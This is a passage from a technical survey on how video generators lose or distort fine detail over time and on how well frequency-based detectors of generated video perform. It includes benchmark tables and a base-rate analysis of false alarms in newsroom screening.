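where D is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all tokens. The output for token i is the average of all the values under these weights. The queries and keys also encode each token's position, so the weights can depend on distance as well as on content.

Older generators such as LaVie handle space and time in separate layers. Their *temporal attention* compares each position only with the same position in other frames. If each position covers a block 8 pixels wide, a sleeve moving 4 pixels per frame leaves its block within two frames. Newer transformers compare every token with every other, so they can match the sleeve after it moves.

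Attention still links patches rather than individual points, because a token usually covers at least 8 by 8 pixels. Suppose the shirt moves three pixels to the right. The attention weights can link a patch of sleeve to its earlier position, but each weight is a single number, so it can't encode that shift. The values must encode where the stripes are within the patch, and later layers must compute how far to move them. A shift of exactly one token is easier, because the network can copy the values unchanged.

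Attention can also blur fine stripes by averaging them across frames. If the values held brightness directly and the stripes moved two pixels between two frames, a token that drew equally on both would average dark with light and get grey. A trained network can avoid this by storing the stripes in a different form, so exact placement is possible with attention but not guaranteed. Ordinary training also puts little weight on errors in such weak waves.

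### Stretching a generator past its trained length

The best-known frequency measurements of this problem come from generators making clips far longer than those they were trained on. *FreeLong* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used LaVie and VideoCrafter2, both trained on 16-frame clips, to generate 128 frames at once. It split the frequencies at 0.125 cycles per pixel or per frame, a quarter of the Nyquist limit, and compared each part with the same part in 16-frame clips.

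Lu and colleagues compared what they call signal-to-noise ratios, not energies. In the long videos, the ratio for low frequencies stayed at 0.93 of its usual value. The ratio for spatial high frequencies fell to 0.68 of its usual value, and textures such as forest paths became soft. The ratio for temporal high frequencies rose to 1.5 times its usual value, which they interpret as flicker. The long videos also contained abrupt changes of motion, which would raise the temporal ratio too.

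They trace both faults partly to attention. With 16 frames, each frame drew mainly on its neighbours, but with 128 frames this pattern was much weaker. Adding frames can weaken it even if the attention scores stay the same. Suppose exp(q · k / √D) is 20 for a frame itself and its two neighbours, and 1 for every other frame. Those three frames get 82% of the weight in a 16-frame clip but only 32% in a 128-frame clip.

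FreeLong therefore computes attention twice, once over all frames and once over only those within eight frames on either side of each frame. It splits both results into low and high frequencies with a Fourier transform over space and time, then combines the low frequencies of the first with the high frequencies of the second. It does this for the early denoising steps and then uses only the attention over nearby frames, because fine detail forms late.

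*FreeLong++* (Lu and Yang, 2025) repeated the test on newer generators, Wan2.1 and LTX-Video. At eight times the trained length, the low frequencies stayed at 0.97 of their usual value and the high ones fell to 0.6. The paper also extended the remedy to several window lengths, each supplying its own band of frequencies. The table compares the methods on both generations of model, using VBench's scores for flicker and image quality (higher is better for both). The sliding window restricts attention to nearby frames, and FreeNoise also reuses the starting noise.

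| Method | Flicker score, older models, 128 frames | Image quality | Flicker score, Wan2.1, 324 frames | Image quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain stretching | 91.44 | 64.76 | 98.88 | 60.52 |
| Sliding window | 94.00 | 66.57 | 96.52 | 66.71 |
| FreeNoise | 94.94 | 67.14 | 97.63 | 67.00 |
| FreeLong | 96.04 | 67.55 | 98.29 | 66.33 |
| FreeLong++ | – | – | 98.57 | 68.82 |

On the older models, FreeLong made video steadier, reducing the mean difference between frames from about 22 brightness levels to 10. It also improved image quality, so it did not simply blur the flicker away.

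Plain stretching had the worst flicker score on the older models but the best on Wan2.1, where its image quality was also the worst. LTX-Video showed the same combination, with a flicker score of 99.40 and an image quality score of 40.05. Stretching therefore loses fine detail on both generations of models, but causes flicker only on the older ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that the newer models Wan, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX instead produced blurred detail and little movement past their trained length. HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX also repeated their content in a loop. To test whether diluted attention was responsible, they blocked more and more of the attention to frames outside the trained length. Both the picture and the movement improved steadily, which is stronger evidence for dilution as the cause than a change in the attention pattern alone.

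Their remedy multiplies positive attention scores for those distant frames by a constant below 1. On videos four times the trained length, it raised VBench's dynamic degree score by 233% and its image quality score by 40.5% over the best earlier method.

Common scores can hide this kind of failure. *LVSA* (2026) reports that Wan2.1's combined VBench score rose from 0.875 at twice the trained length to 0.891 at six times, while the video became increasingly static. At six times the length, its subject-consistency score was 0.991, compared with 0.917 for a method that preserved movement. The test used only five prompts, but the problem is general because a frozen subject is perfectly consistent. Stretching a video past the trained length can cause flicker in one generator and over-coherence in another.

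### Errors that feed on themselves

An autoregressive generator makes a few frames at a time, which avoids one very long calculation. It stores the keys and values of earlier frames and uses them to generate the next frames, so errors can spread from one frame to later ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FreqForcing*, ran Self-Forcing, a fast generator trained on five-second clips, for much longer than that. Relative to the first 81 frames, temporal high frequencies rose and then fell, as excessive flicker gave way to nearly static video. A detector that sampled 16 frames from such a video could find either flicker or over-coherence, depending on which part it sampled.

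Spatial low frequencies also declined as the colours drifted, whereas in FreeLong's test these frequencies had stayed almost stable. The difference makes sense because an autoregressive generator can repeatedly pass on a slight colour error, while the older models generated all 128 frames together.

FreqForcing's remedy also treats low and high frequencies separately, taking the low spatial frequencies of the attention output from a calculation anchored to the opening frames and the high ones from recent frames. In two-minute videos, this raised the dynamic degree from 27.37 to 65.41 and image quality from 61.47 to 69.39. Neither score measures whether the texture became steadier.

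Long generated videos sometimes gain false detail rather than lose real detail. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) attributes most of the visible damage to high frequencies added in the last denoising steps. These errors may be negligible in a short clip, but they grow as each new clip builds on the one before. *LongForcing* (2026) likewise shows oversaturated colours and high-frequency artifacts late in generated videos.

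Researchers usually check for such drift by comparing the beginning of a video with its end. *Train Short, Inference Long* (2026) subtracts the image quality score of the first two seconds from that of the last two. Sundar, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Action Forcing*, look at fine detail more directly. Their models continue real footage from a small rover for six seconds while following steering commands. For each continuation they compute

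loss = V(start) − V(end)

where V is the variance of the frame after a Laplacian filter. They then subtract the median loss of seven models on the same scene, because some scenes are harder than others, and flag a video if the result is above 150.

The check flagged between 5% and 45% of each model's moving videos. These percentages are for comparing models and don't measure how often detail visibly fades. The score agreed only moderately with human judgement, with an AUC of 0.68 on 112 videos, 13 of which people had labelled as degraded. Artifacts late in a video could also distort the score, because false grain raises the Laplacian variance and can hide the loss of real texture.

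### Detail that was out of sight

A generator can't match detail to earlier frames if none of them contains it. When a man walks past a hedge at 4 pixels per frame, he uncovers a new strip of leaves 4 pixels wide in every frame. Over the four frames that share one latent frame, the strip grows to 16 pixels, or two blocks. The generator has to invent these leaves and then keep them the same in later frames. If a second person briefly hides them, the same leaves should reappear, so the generator also needs a memory of them.

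Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, studied how much old frames can contribute to such a memory. They converted the frames of long videos into latents, split each latent into bands of spatial frequency, and measured how strongly each band correlated with the same band in later frames. The correlation fell with distance in every band, but much faster in the high ones. They then found the highest frequency r* that was still stable at a distance of t frames, and it followed roughly a power law:

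r*(t) ∝ t^(−b)

Layout and identity therefore persist, while fine appearance and local movement soon become unpredictable from the same place in an old frame.

Motion alone could produce much of this result. If a wave with a frequency of f cycles per pixel moves at v pixels per frame, its correlation with itself at a fixed position after t frames is cos(2πfvt), which first reaches zero after 1/(4fv) frames. At one pixel per frame, the correlation reaches zero after one frame for the shirt's stripes, at 0.25 cycles per pixel, and after five frames for a fold at 0.05. The stable frequency would then fall as 1/t even if the cloth never changed. The measurement describes well how images change at a fixed position, but it doesn't show that the texture on a surface fades.

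The bands also cover mostly coarse detail, because the latent holds individual leaves and threads in its channels.

FadeMem uses this finding to decide what to store. It keeps at most 12 entries for past frames. To make room for a new one, it merges two neighbouring entries, nearly always older ones, by averaging their keys and values. Without retraining, this raised the average VBench score of one-minute videos from 80.55 to 80.93, and brief extra training raised it to 81.59.

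These are modest gains in general quality. Averaging may preserve the outline of the hedge but lose the arrangement of its leaves, and the generator would then have to produce a new one.

Methods that reduce attention to distant frames have a similar drawback. *DecMem* (2026) argues that mechanically lowering the weight of these frames, as UltraViCo does, cuts the generator off from information it may need. Concentrating on nearby frames protects current detail, but it makes it harder to restore a surface that has been hidden for several seconds.

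### Sharpness against steadiness

Blurring is an easy way to avoid flicker. Halving the contrast of a jittering wave cuts the energy of its frame-to-frame changes to a quarter, even if the wave's position is no more accurate.

Training on squared error encourages this blur, as it did with the grey sleeve. Suppose a network can locate a wave only to within a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of s pixels. Averaging over the possible positions multiplies the wave's amplitude by

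e^(−2π²f²s²)

Suppose a generator's estimate of where a pattern belongs in the next frame has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of half a pixel. If the generator averages over the possible positions, a wave at 0.4 cycles per pixel keeps 21% of its power, while one at 0.04 keeps 98%. Choosing a single position keeps the wave sharp, but the wave can flicker if the error changes from frame to frame.

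Yoon, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *FRAG*, found both failures in video editing when they changed how many frames the editor's attention or similar layers combined. Combining all the frames in a clip blurred the picture, while combining only two to four made it flicker. They illustrate this with example frames, not measurements. Their method combines many frames at first, then fewer as fine detail forms. Adding it to the TokenFlow editor raised the PSNR of high frequencies from 13.1 to 16.3 decibels in areas the edit should have left alone.

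The clearest demonstration comes from enlarging videos. *VideoGigaGAN* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2024) builds on GigaGAN, an image enlarger that generates convincing texture but causes flicker when applied to each frame separately. The paper compares methods on videos enlarged fourfold in width and height, using the warping error and a perceptual distance, which measures how far a frame's features are from those of the original.

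| Video | Warping error (×10⁻³, lower is steadier) | Perceptual distance (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bicubic enlargement, a smooth interpolation | 1.161 | 0.3396 |
| BasicVSR++, an earlier enlarger | 1.401 | 0.1786 |
| VideoGigaGAN | 2.313 | 0.1582 |
| Original high-resolution video | 2.127 | – |

The blurriest method had little more than half the warping error of the real video. Xu and colleagues point out that a video of black frames would score a perfect zero. The real video probably scores badly because small errors in the estimated motion leave large differences between frames where detail is sharp, as the displacement formula predicts.

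They therefore propose a second measure, which estimates the motion in the enlarged video and uses it to shift the original frames. By this measure, bicubic enlargement becomes the worst method they tested, with an error of 2.423, compared with 2.127 when the original's own motion is used. But the enlarged video now affects the score only through its estimated motion, so texture that shimmered without changing that estimate would not affect the score. Several blurry methods also still scored slightly better than the original.

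Xu and colleagues used this second measure to see what each part of their system contributed.

| Version of the enlarger | Perceptual distance | Second warping error (×10⁻³) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GigaGAN on separate frames | 0.2031 | 2.497 |
| With temporal attention | 0.2029 | 2.462 |
| With features shifted along the motion | 0.1551 | 2.187 |
| With blurring before each reduction in size | 0.1621 | 2.152 |
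| With a separate path for high frequencies | 0.1582 | 2.177 |

Shifting features along the estimated motion reduced the error about eight times as much as temporal attention, which barely helped. This is consistent with the argument that linking positions across frames isn't enough to place detail. It is weaker evidence about today's transformers, because the attention here compared each position only with the same position in other frames.

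The blurring step deals with aliasing inside the network. GigaGAN shrinks its internal picture by keeping every second position, and the smaller picture can't represent waves above 0.25 cycles per original pixel. Suppose a building's windows form a pattern at 0.4 cycles per pixel, and the building moves one pixel to the right per frame. After the reduction, the pattern appears at 0.2 cycles per new pixel and moves two new pixels to the left per frame. The windows then shimmer while the walls move normally.

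A small filter before the reduction removes nearly all of that wave. It also removes about four fifths of the power at 0.2 cycles per pixel, a frequency the smaller grid could have represented. Xu and colleagues found that filtering softened the picture, so they sent the removed high frequencies around the reduction and back into the decoder. This restored some sharpness but slightly increased the error.

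The last two rows of the table still show a trade-off between blur and flicker, but the complete system scored better than GigaGAN on both. The trade-off therefore depends on the particular methods and measures used, and fine detail in real video can be both sharp and steady.

A generator can also keep detail steady by copying it between frames. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flowing Fidelity to Detail for Efficient High-Resolution Video Generation*, found this in FlashVideo, which makes a small video first and then adds detail at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. They blurred and shrank real videos, added noise to the latents, and trained the second stage to restore the originals. When the noise was weak, below step 400 on their scale, the network copied details across frames and left faults uncorrected.

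Copying probably worked in training because independent noise hides different parts of a texture in different frames, so other frames can supply what is missing. In a generated video, several frames may share the same malformed eye or branch, and copying would make the fault steadier. Noise above step 800, however, destroyed too much of the first video. Zhang and colleagues chose steps 650 to 750, which forced the network to rebuild small structures but left the larger ones in place.

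They kept attention across all positions and frames because it held details together during large movements. Their evidence for this is a set of selected examples. On VBench, the finished system scored 98.56 for flicker and 66.96 for image quality, while CogVideoX-5B, the basis for their first stage, scored 98.66 and 62.90. The extra sharpness therefore reduced steadiness only slightly on the flicker test, but that test uses static scenes and avoids moving hair and cloth, which are the hardest to keep steady.

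## How well frequency-based detectors work

The traces that autoencoders leave in fine detail help detection only if they also appear in videos from generators the detector was not trained on. Corvi and colleagues built a detector around the diagonal middle and high frequencies, where they had found traces that partly survive compression. Other researchers call it WaveRep, after the wavelet-band replacement in its training.

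### Training on matched fakes

Corvi and colleagues took 1,700 real clips from YouTube and used Pyramid Flow to generate 1,700 videos from the clips' captions. They then passed the real clips through Pyramid Flow's autoencoder and labelled the 1,700 reconstructions as generated too. Since each reconstruction shows the same scene as its original, the detector can tell them apart only by what the autoencoder changed.

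Some of those changes are poor clues. A slight shift in colour may be peculiar to one autoencoder, and detail along the horizontal and vertical axes is easy to confuse with codec traces. The next step therefore removes some of these changes by splitting each frame of a fake into the 16 Haar wavelet bands described earlier, replacing some of them with the same bands from the real original, and reassembling the frame. The replaced bands vary and may contain the coarse picture or detail along the two axes, but the diagonal middle-to-high bands always come from the fake. After such a swap, the shading on a man's shirt can be exactly as the camera recorded it, while the diagonal detail in the weave still carries the autoencoder's traces.

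The detector is DINOv2, an existing image network, retrained on crops of 504 by 504 pixels. It scores up to 64 frames of a video separately and classifies the video by the average score. Band replacement is applied only 10% of the time during training, so most fakes keep their other clues, and the network is encouraged but not forced to use diagonal detail.

The next table gives average results on videos from Allegro, CogVideoX 1.5, Mochi-1 and OpenSora-Plan, none of which were used to train the detector. CutMix, a common training method, pastes part of one picture into another.

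| Training | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real and generated videos | 71.0% | 0.947 |
| With reconstructions added | 88.2% | 0.976 |
| With reconstructions and CutMix | 88.7% | 0.979 |
| With reconstructions and band replacement | 91.8% | 0.987 |

The reconstructions account for 17 of the 21 points gained, and band replacement for fewer than four. Without either, the first detector already had an AUC of 0.947, so it ranked most generated videos above most real ones. But many scores fell on the wrong side of 0.5, the cutoff for calling a video generated, and much of the improvement came from moving scores to the correct side.

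Labelling reconstructions as generated may also lead the detector to flag real clips that someone has enlarged or cleaned up with a similar network, because those clips could contain the same traces.

### Fifteen generators

Corvi and colleagues then compared WaveRep with six other detectors on 15 generators. The table shows the closest competitors. DeMamba is a video detector trained on ten generators, while RINE and DMID are image detectors that the team retrained on Pyramid Flow videos. The last column shows the share of generated videos caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

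| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaveRep | 94.3% | 0.985 | 94.5% |
| DeMamba, original training | 84.0% | 0.907 | 74.4% |
| RINE, retrained | 85.2% | 0.970 | 86.7% |
| DMID, retrained | 83.8% | 0.983 | 93.6% |

WaveRep's lowest balanced accuracies were 81.4% on HotShot and 85.0% on CogVideoX 1.5. Its lead over the retrained DMID was 10.5 points at the default threshold of 0.5, but less than one point when each detector's threshold was set to give 5% false alarms. Choosing WaveRep over DMID would therefore mainly help users who have to rely on the default threshold because they can't adjust it on suitable real videos.

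### What the time axis adds

WaveRep ignores frame order. When Corvi and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with Hiera, a network that analyzes 16 frames together, balanced accuracy fell from 91.8% to 73.2%. The two networks also differ in design and earlier training, so the drop doesn't prove that changes over time are useless. Corvi and colleagues say they did not design their method to capture temporal traces, and that researchers still need to characterize these traces.

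Other frequency-based work has so far gained little from modeling how frames relate over time. Zhang and Wan's SpecSem-Net, which combines filtered fine detail with the content of the frame, reached 87.3% accuracy with a layer that relates frames to one another and 85.9% when the frames were averaged instead. This fits with Michels and colleagues' finding that a frequency-based detector still worked on datasets where motion-based ones failed.

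### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Li and colleagues retested WaveRep's released weights in May 2026, alongside their own detector, VINA. They used four video benchmarks. Three of them (DeepTraceReward, Magic Videos and GenBuster++) consist largely of output from commercial generators.

| Benchmark | WaveRep accuracy | WaveRep average precision | VINA accuracy | VINA average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
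| GenVideo | 91.5% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 99.3% |
| DeepTraceReward | 88.3% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Magic Videos | 56.6% | 89.0% | 77.1% | 95.1% |
| GenBuster++ | 53.4% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| Average | 72.4% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 97.7% |

WaveRep's average precision is much higher than its accuracy because average precision depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose ten real clips score between 0.55 and 0.70, and ten generated clips between 0.80 and 0.95. Every generated clip scores above every real one, so average precision is 100%. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the detector labels every clip as generated and is right half the time. Moving the cutoff to 0.75 would make it right every time. WaveRep had a similar gap on videos from the generator Seaweed, with an average precision of 99.2% and an accuracy of 58.8%.

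Changing the threshold can't fix every poor result. WaveRep's average precision on GenBuster++ is 73.9%, compared with about 50% for random scores, since half the clips are generated. At 73.9%, WaveRep ranks many real clips as more likely to be generated than clips that actually are, so no threshold can separate them correctly.

Finding the right threshold also requires labelled videos similar to those being checked, and the best value changes with the source. On GenVideo, Li and colleagues' scores imply that WaveRep flagged about 11.5% of the real clips, while Corvi and colleagues' own results imply less than 3%. Neither paper explains the difference, though the number of frames scored per video could contribute. Cakiroglu and colleagues found a similar drift on DVF's real clips.

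### Image detectors on video frames

Li and colleagues ran image detectors on video frames. RINE averaged 79.6% accuracy on four image benchmarks but 51.5% on the video benchmarks, and NPR fell from 80.3% to 51.7%. Newer image detectors did better, with B-Free falling from 91.2% to 70.6% and DDA from 87.1% to 68.9%.

On GenVideo, the detector RINE caught only 8.5% of generated clips on average. DDA caught 91%, but judging by its other scores, it also flagged roughly 65% of the real ones. Li and colleagues attribute DDA's errors to a threshold that no longer suits the lower noise levels of video.

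VINA's remedy is to train one detector on both images and video frames. It adds a *contrastive loss*, which brings the features of real images closer to those of real video frames, and does the same for generated ones. For sample i with features zᵢ, scaled to a length of 1, the loss is

Lᵢ = −mean over p of log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) ]

Here p runs over samples with the same label from the other medium, k runs over all other samples in the training batch, and the constant τ is 0.07. The loss is low if a generated image's features are more similar to those of generated video frames than to those of other samples.

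| Training data | Accuracy on video | Accuracy on images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images only | 68.4% | 89.8% |
| Video only | 88.7% | 79.8% |
| Both | 89.8% | 92.9% |
| Both, with the contrastive loss | 90.4% | 94.1% |

Most of the gain on video comes from including real and generated video in the training data. The images and the new loss function together add less than two points. Applying compression, blur and similar damage to the training images was a poor substitute for video, raising video accuracy to 73.5% at best.

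VINA uses only the middle frame of each video. In a version without the contrastive loss, averaging over eight frames instead of using one raised accuracy from 90.3% to 90.4%. VINA is not strictly a frequency-based detector, because nothing in its training directs it to particular frequencies.

### How much resolution a detector needs

VINA shrinks each frame until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to a square. For a frame 1,080 pixels high, shrinking removes spatial frequencies above about 0.12 cycles per pixel. WaveRep keeps the original pixels but analyzes a single 504-by-504 crop, which covers 12% of a 1,920-by-1,080 frame. If that crop contains only a blank wall, the detector receives no detail from a person's hair or shirt elsewhere in the frame.

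*Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026), an earlier paper that shares several authors with VINA, argued for keeping a video's native resolution. It was presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. In the later tests by Li and colleagues, its detector averaged 85.0% on the four video benchmarks, behind VINA's 90.4%, although VINA's video training data came from the earlier paper. On Magic Videos, which consists mostly of high-resolution commercial output, the native-resolution detector did better, with 81.3% to VINA's 77.1%. The two detectors use different networks, so resolution may not be the reason.

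When only VINA's input size changed, its accuracy on video was 90.4% at 256 pixels, 89.4% at 384, 90.0% at 448 and 92.5% at 512. More pixels may help, but the gain is small and irregular. Some of the evidence that a video is generated must lie in coarser detail that remains after the video is shrunk.

SpecSem-Net also shrinks its frames, to 224 by 224 pixels. Zhang and Wan trained it on Kinetics clips and three open generators, then tested it on five commercial ones. Its accuracy was 93.6% on Veo, 92.1% on Kling, 91.6% on Hailuo, 85.6% on Wan and 79.3% on Sora. Half of the test videos are demonstrations that the companies chose to publish. The other half were generated from descriptions of real Kinetics clips, which controls for their subject matter but not for differences in compression between Kinetics and the commercial videos.

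They also varied the filter that removes coarse detail.

| Frequencies removed (cycles per pixel of the shrunken frame) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 83.3% |
| Below about 0.07 | 83.4% |
| Below about 0.14 | 87.3% |
| Below 0.5 | 86.8% |

Even without a filter, accuracy was only four points lower, so the network can extract much of the useful detail without one. The result in the last row is more surprising, because that filter removes everything within 0.5 cycles per pixel of the centre of the frequency map. Only the corners remain, where waves are fine in both directions and therefore diagonal. The other branch of SpecSem-Net still receives the whole frame, but a network using only that content had reached just 56%. The corners therefore appear to contain a good deal of evidence, which supports Corvi and colleagues' choice of the diagonals.

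Compression and blur make detection harder. At a CRF of 23, SpecSem-Net's accuracy fell to 82.0% with H.264 and 78.8% with the newer H.265. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduced accuracy to 64.1%, though average precision was still 91.1%. The reported scores imply that most errors on blurred clips were real videos flagged as generated, as one would expect if the detector treated softness as a sign of generation.

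### Newer generators and clips from the web

*EA-Swin* (Mai, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) tested WaveRep's released weights on a larger set of recent generators, using about as many real clips as generated ones in each comparison.

| Generator | Accuracy | Generated clips caught | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veo 3 | 84.1% | 98.0% | 0.950 |
| Wan 2 | 72.2% | 75.5% | 0.804 |
| Sora 2 | 63.6% | 57.9% | 0.702 |
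| Kling 2 | 60.6% | 53.3% | 0.702 |
| Gen-4 | 38.9% | 8.4% | 0.406 |

The test used equal numbers of real and generated clips, so accuracy is the average of the share of generated clips caught and the share of real clips passed. The false alarm rate must therefore have been about 30% in every row. Some of the "real" clips are recordings of computer-rendered video games, which may have caused some of the false alarms. The game recordings can't explain why WaveRep caught nearly every Veo 3 clip but few from Gen-4. Its AUC for Gen-4 is below 0.5, so it usually gave a real clip a higher score than a Gen-4 clip.

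WaveRep was trained only on Pyramid Flow, while Mai and colleagues retrained the other detectors on their own data, which included Sora 2 and Veo 3. The test is therefore a poor comparison of training methods, but it shows that the released detector performs unevenly on newer videos. Mai and colleagues' own detector, which analyzes features from a video network instead of frequencies, averaged 97.4% on generators absent from its training. However, its real training and test clips came from the same collections, so it may have benefited from features of those collections.

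There is less evidence on clips shared online. The GenVideo benchmark includes WildScrape, a set of generated videos collected from the web. Li and colleagues found that WaveRep caught 81.9% of them and VINA caught 70.4%, VINA's lowest rate for any source in the benchmark. They also tested still images from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, on which VINA's balanced accuracy was 97–98% and WaveRep's was 75–83%. These results may not carry over to video, because videos from those sites have usually also been through a video codec.

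### NVIDIA's detector for newsrooms

A descendant of WaveRep is already available as a product. NVIDIA (2026) announced its Synthetic Video Detector at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, and offers it to editorial, forensics and media teams. The model card, NVIDIA's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), dates the first release to April and cites a paper by Corvi and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA. The detector combines DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, and uses the same 504-pixel crops. Its training data contained 1,400 videos from each of four generators: Pyramid Flow, Open-Sora Plan, Allegro and Cosmos-Predict1. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it analyzes low-level statistical and frequency traces and scores both the whole video and individual frames.

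The model card for NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector reports an accuracy of 85.64% on 4,000 internal test videos for version 1.0.0. *The Synthetic Video Detector NVIDIA NIM microservice*, published later in the trade magazine Broadcast, gives higher figures from NVIDIA's testing. Accuracy was at best 92% without compression, falling to 87% with 15% compression and 82% with 50%. Those compression levels don't correspond to a standard codec setting, so the results aren't directly comparable with tests at a given CRF.

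None of these figures separates false alarms from missed videos. Biometric Update's *Nvidia brings synthetic video detection to enterprise AI platform* points out that NVIDIA reports neither rate and gives no results for individual generators. NVIDIA says it biased the detector toward false alarms for safety. This makes the unreported false alarm rate more important, especially where the detector will check large amounts of ordinary footage. Wowza (2026), a streaming company with more than 35,000 deployments of its media server, plans to offer the detector for live video.

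### When few clips are generated

Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 clips, 100 of them generated. It uses a detector that catches 94.5% of generated clips at a 5% false alarm rate, which was WaveRep's average in Corvi and colleagues' tests. The detector flags about 95 of the generated clips and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 16% of the flagged clips are generated.

In general, if a share p of all clips is generated, and the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share a of the real ones, then the share of flags that are correct is

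p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · a)

| Share of clips generated | Generated clips flagged, out of 10,000 clips | Real clips flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,725 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 945 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Most benchmarks have about as many generated clips as real ones, as in the first row. When 1% of clips are generated, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half of the flagged clips to be generated, assuming the detector didn't miss more generated clips as a result.

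The flags are still useful for deciding what to check first. In the newsroom's case, an editor could examine 590 clips instead of 10,000 and find nearly all the generated ones. GamesBeat's *Nvidia AI helps newsrooms detect fake videos* describes using NVIDIA's score this way, as one more signal alongside established verification. But 495 of the 590 flagged clips are real, so an editor who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse the people who supplied them.

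GenVideo contains a case much like this, with 56 Sora clips against about 10,000 real ones. In Li and colleagues' retest, WaveRep caught 49 of the 56 but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 1,150 real clips, so only 4% of its flags were correct. VINA caught 42 and flagged about 180 real clips, so more than four out of five of its flags were wrong even though its false alarm rate was below 2%.
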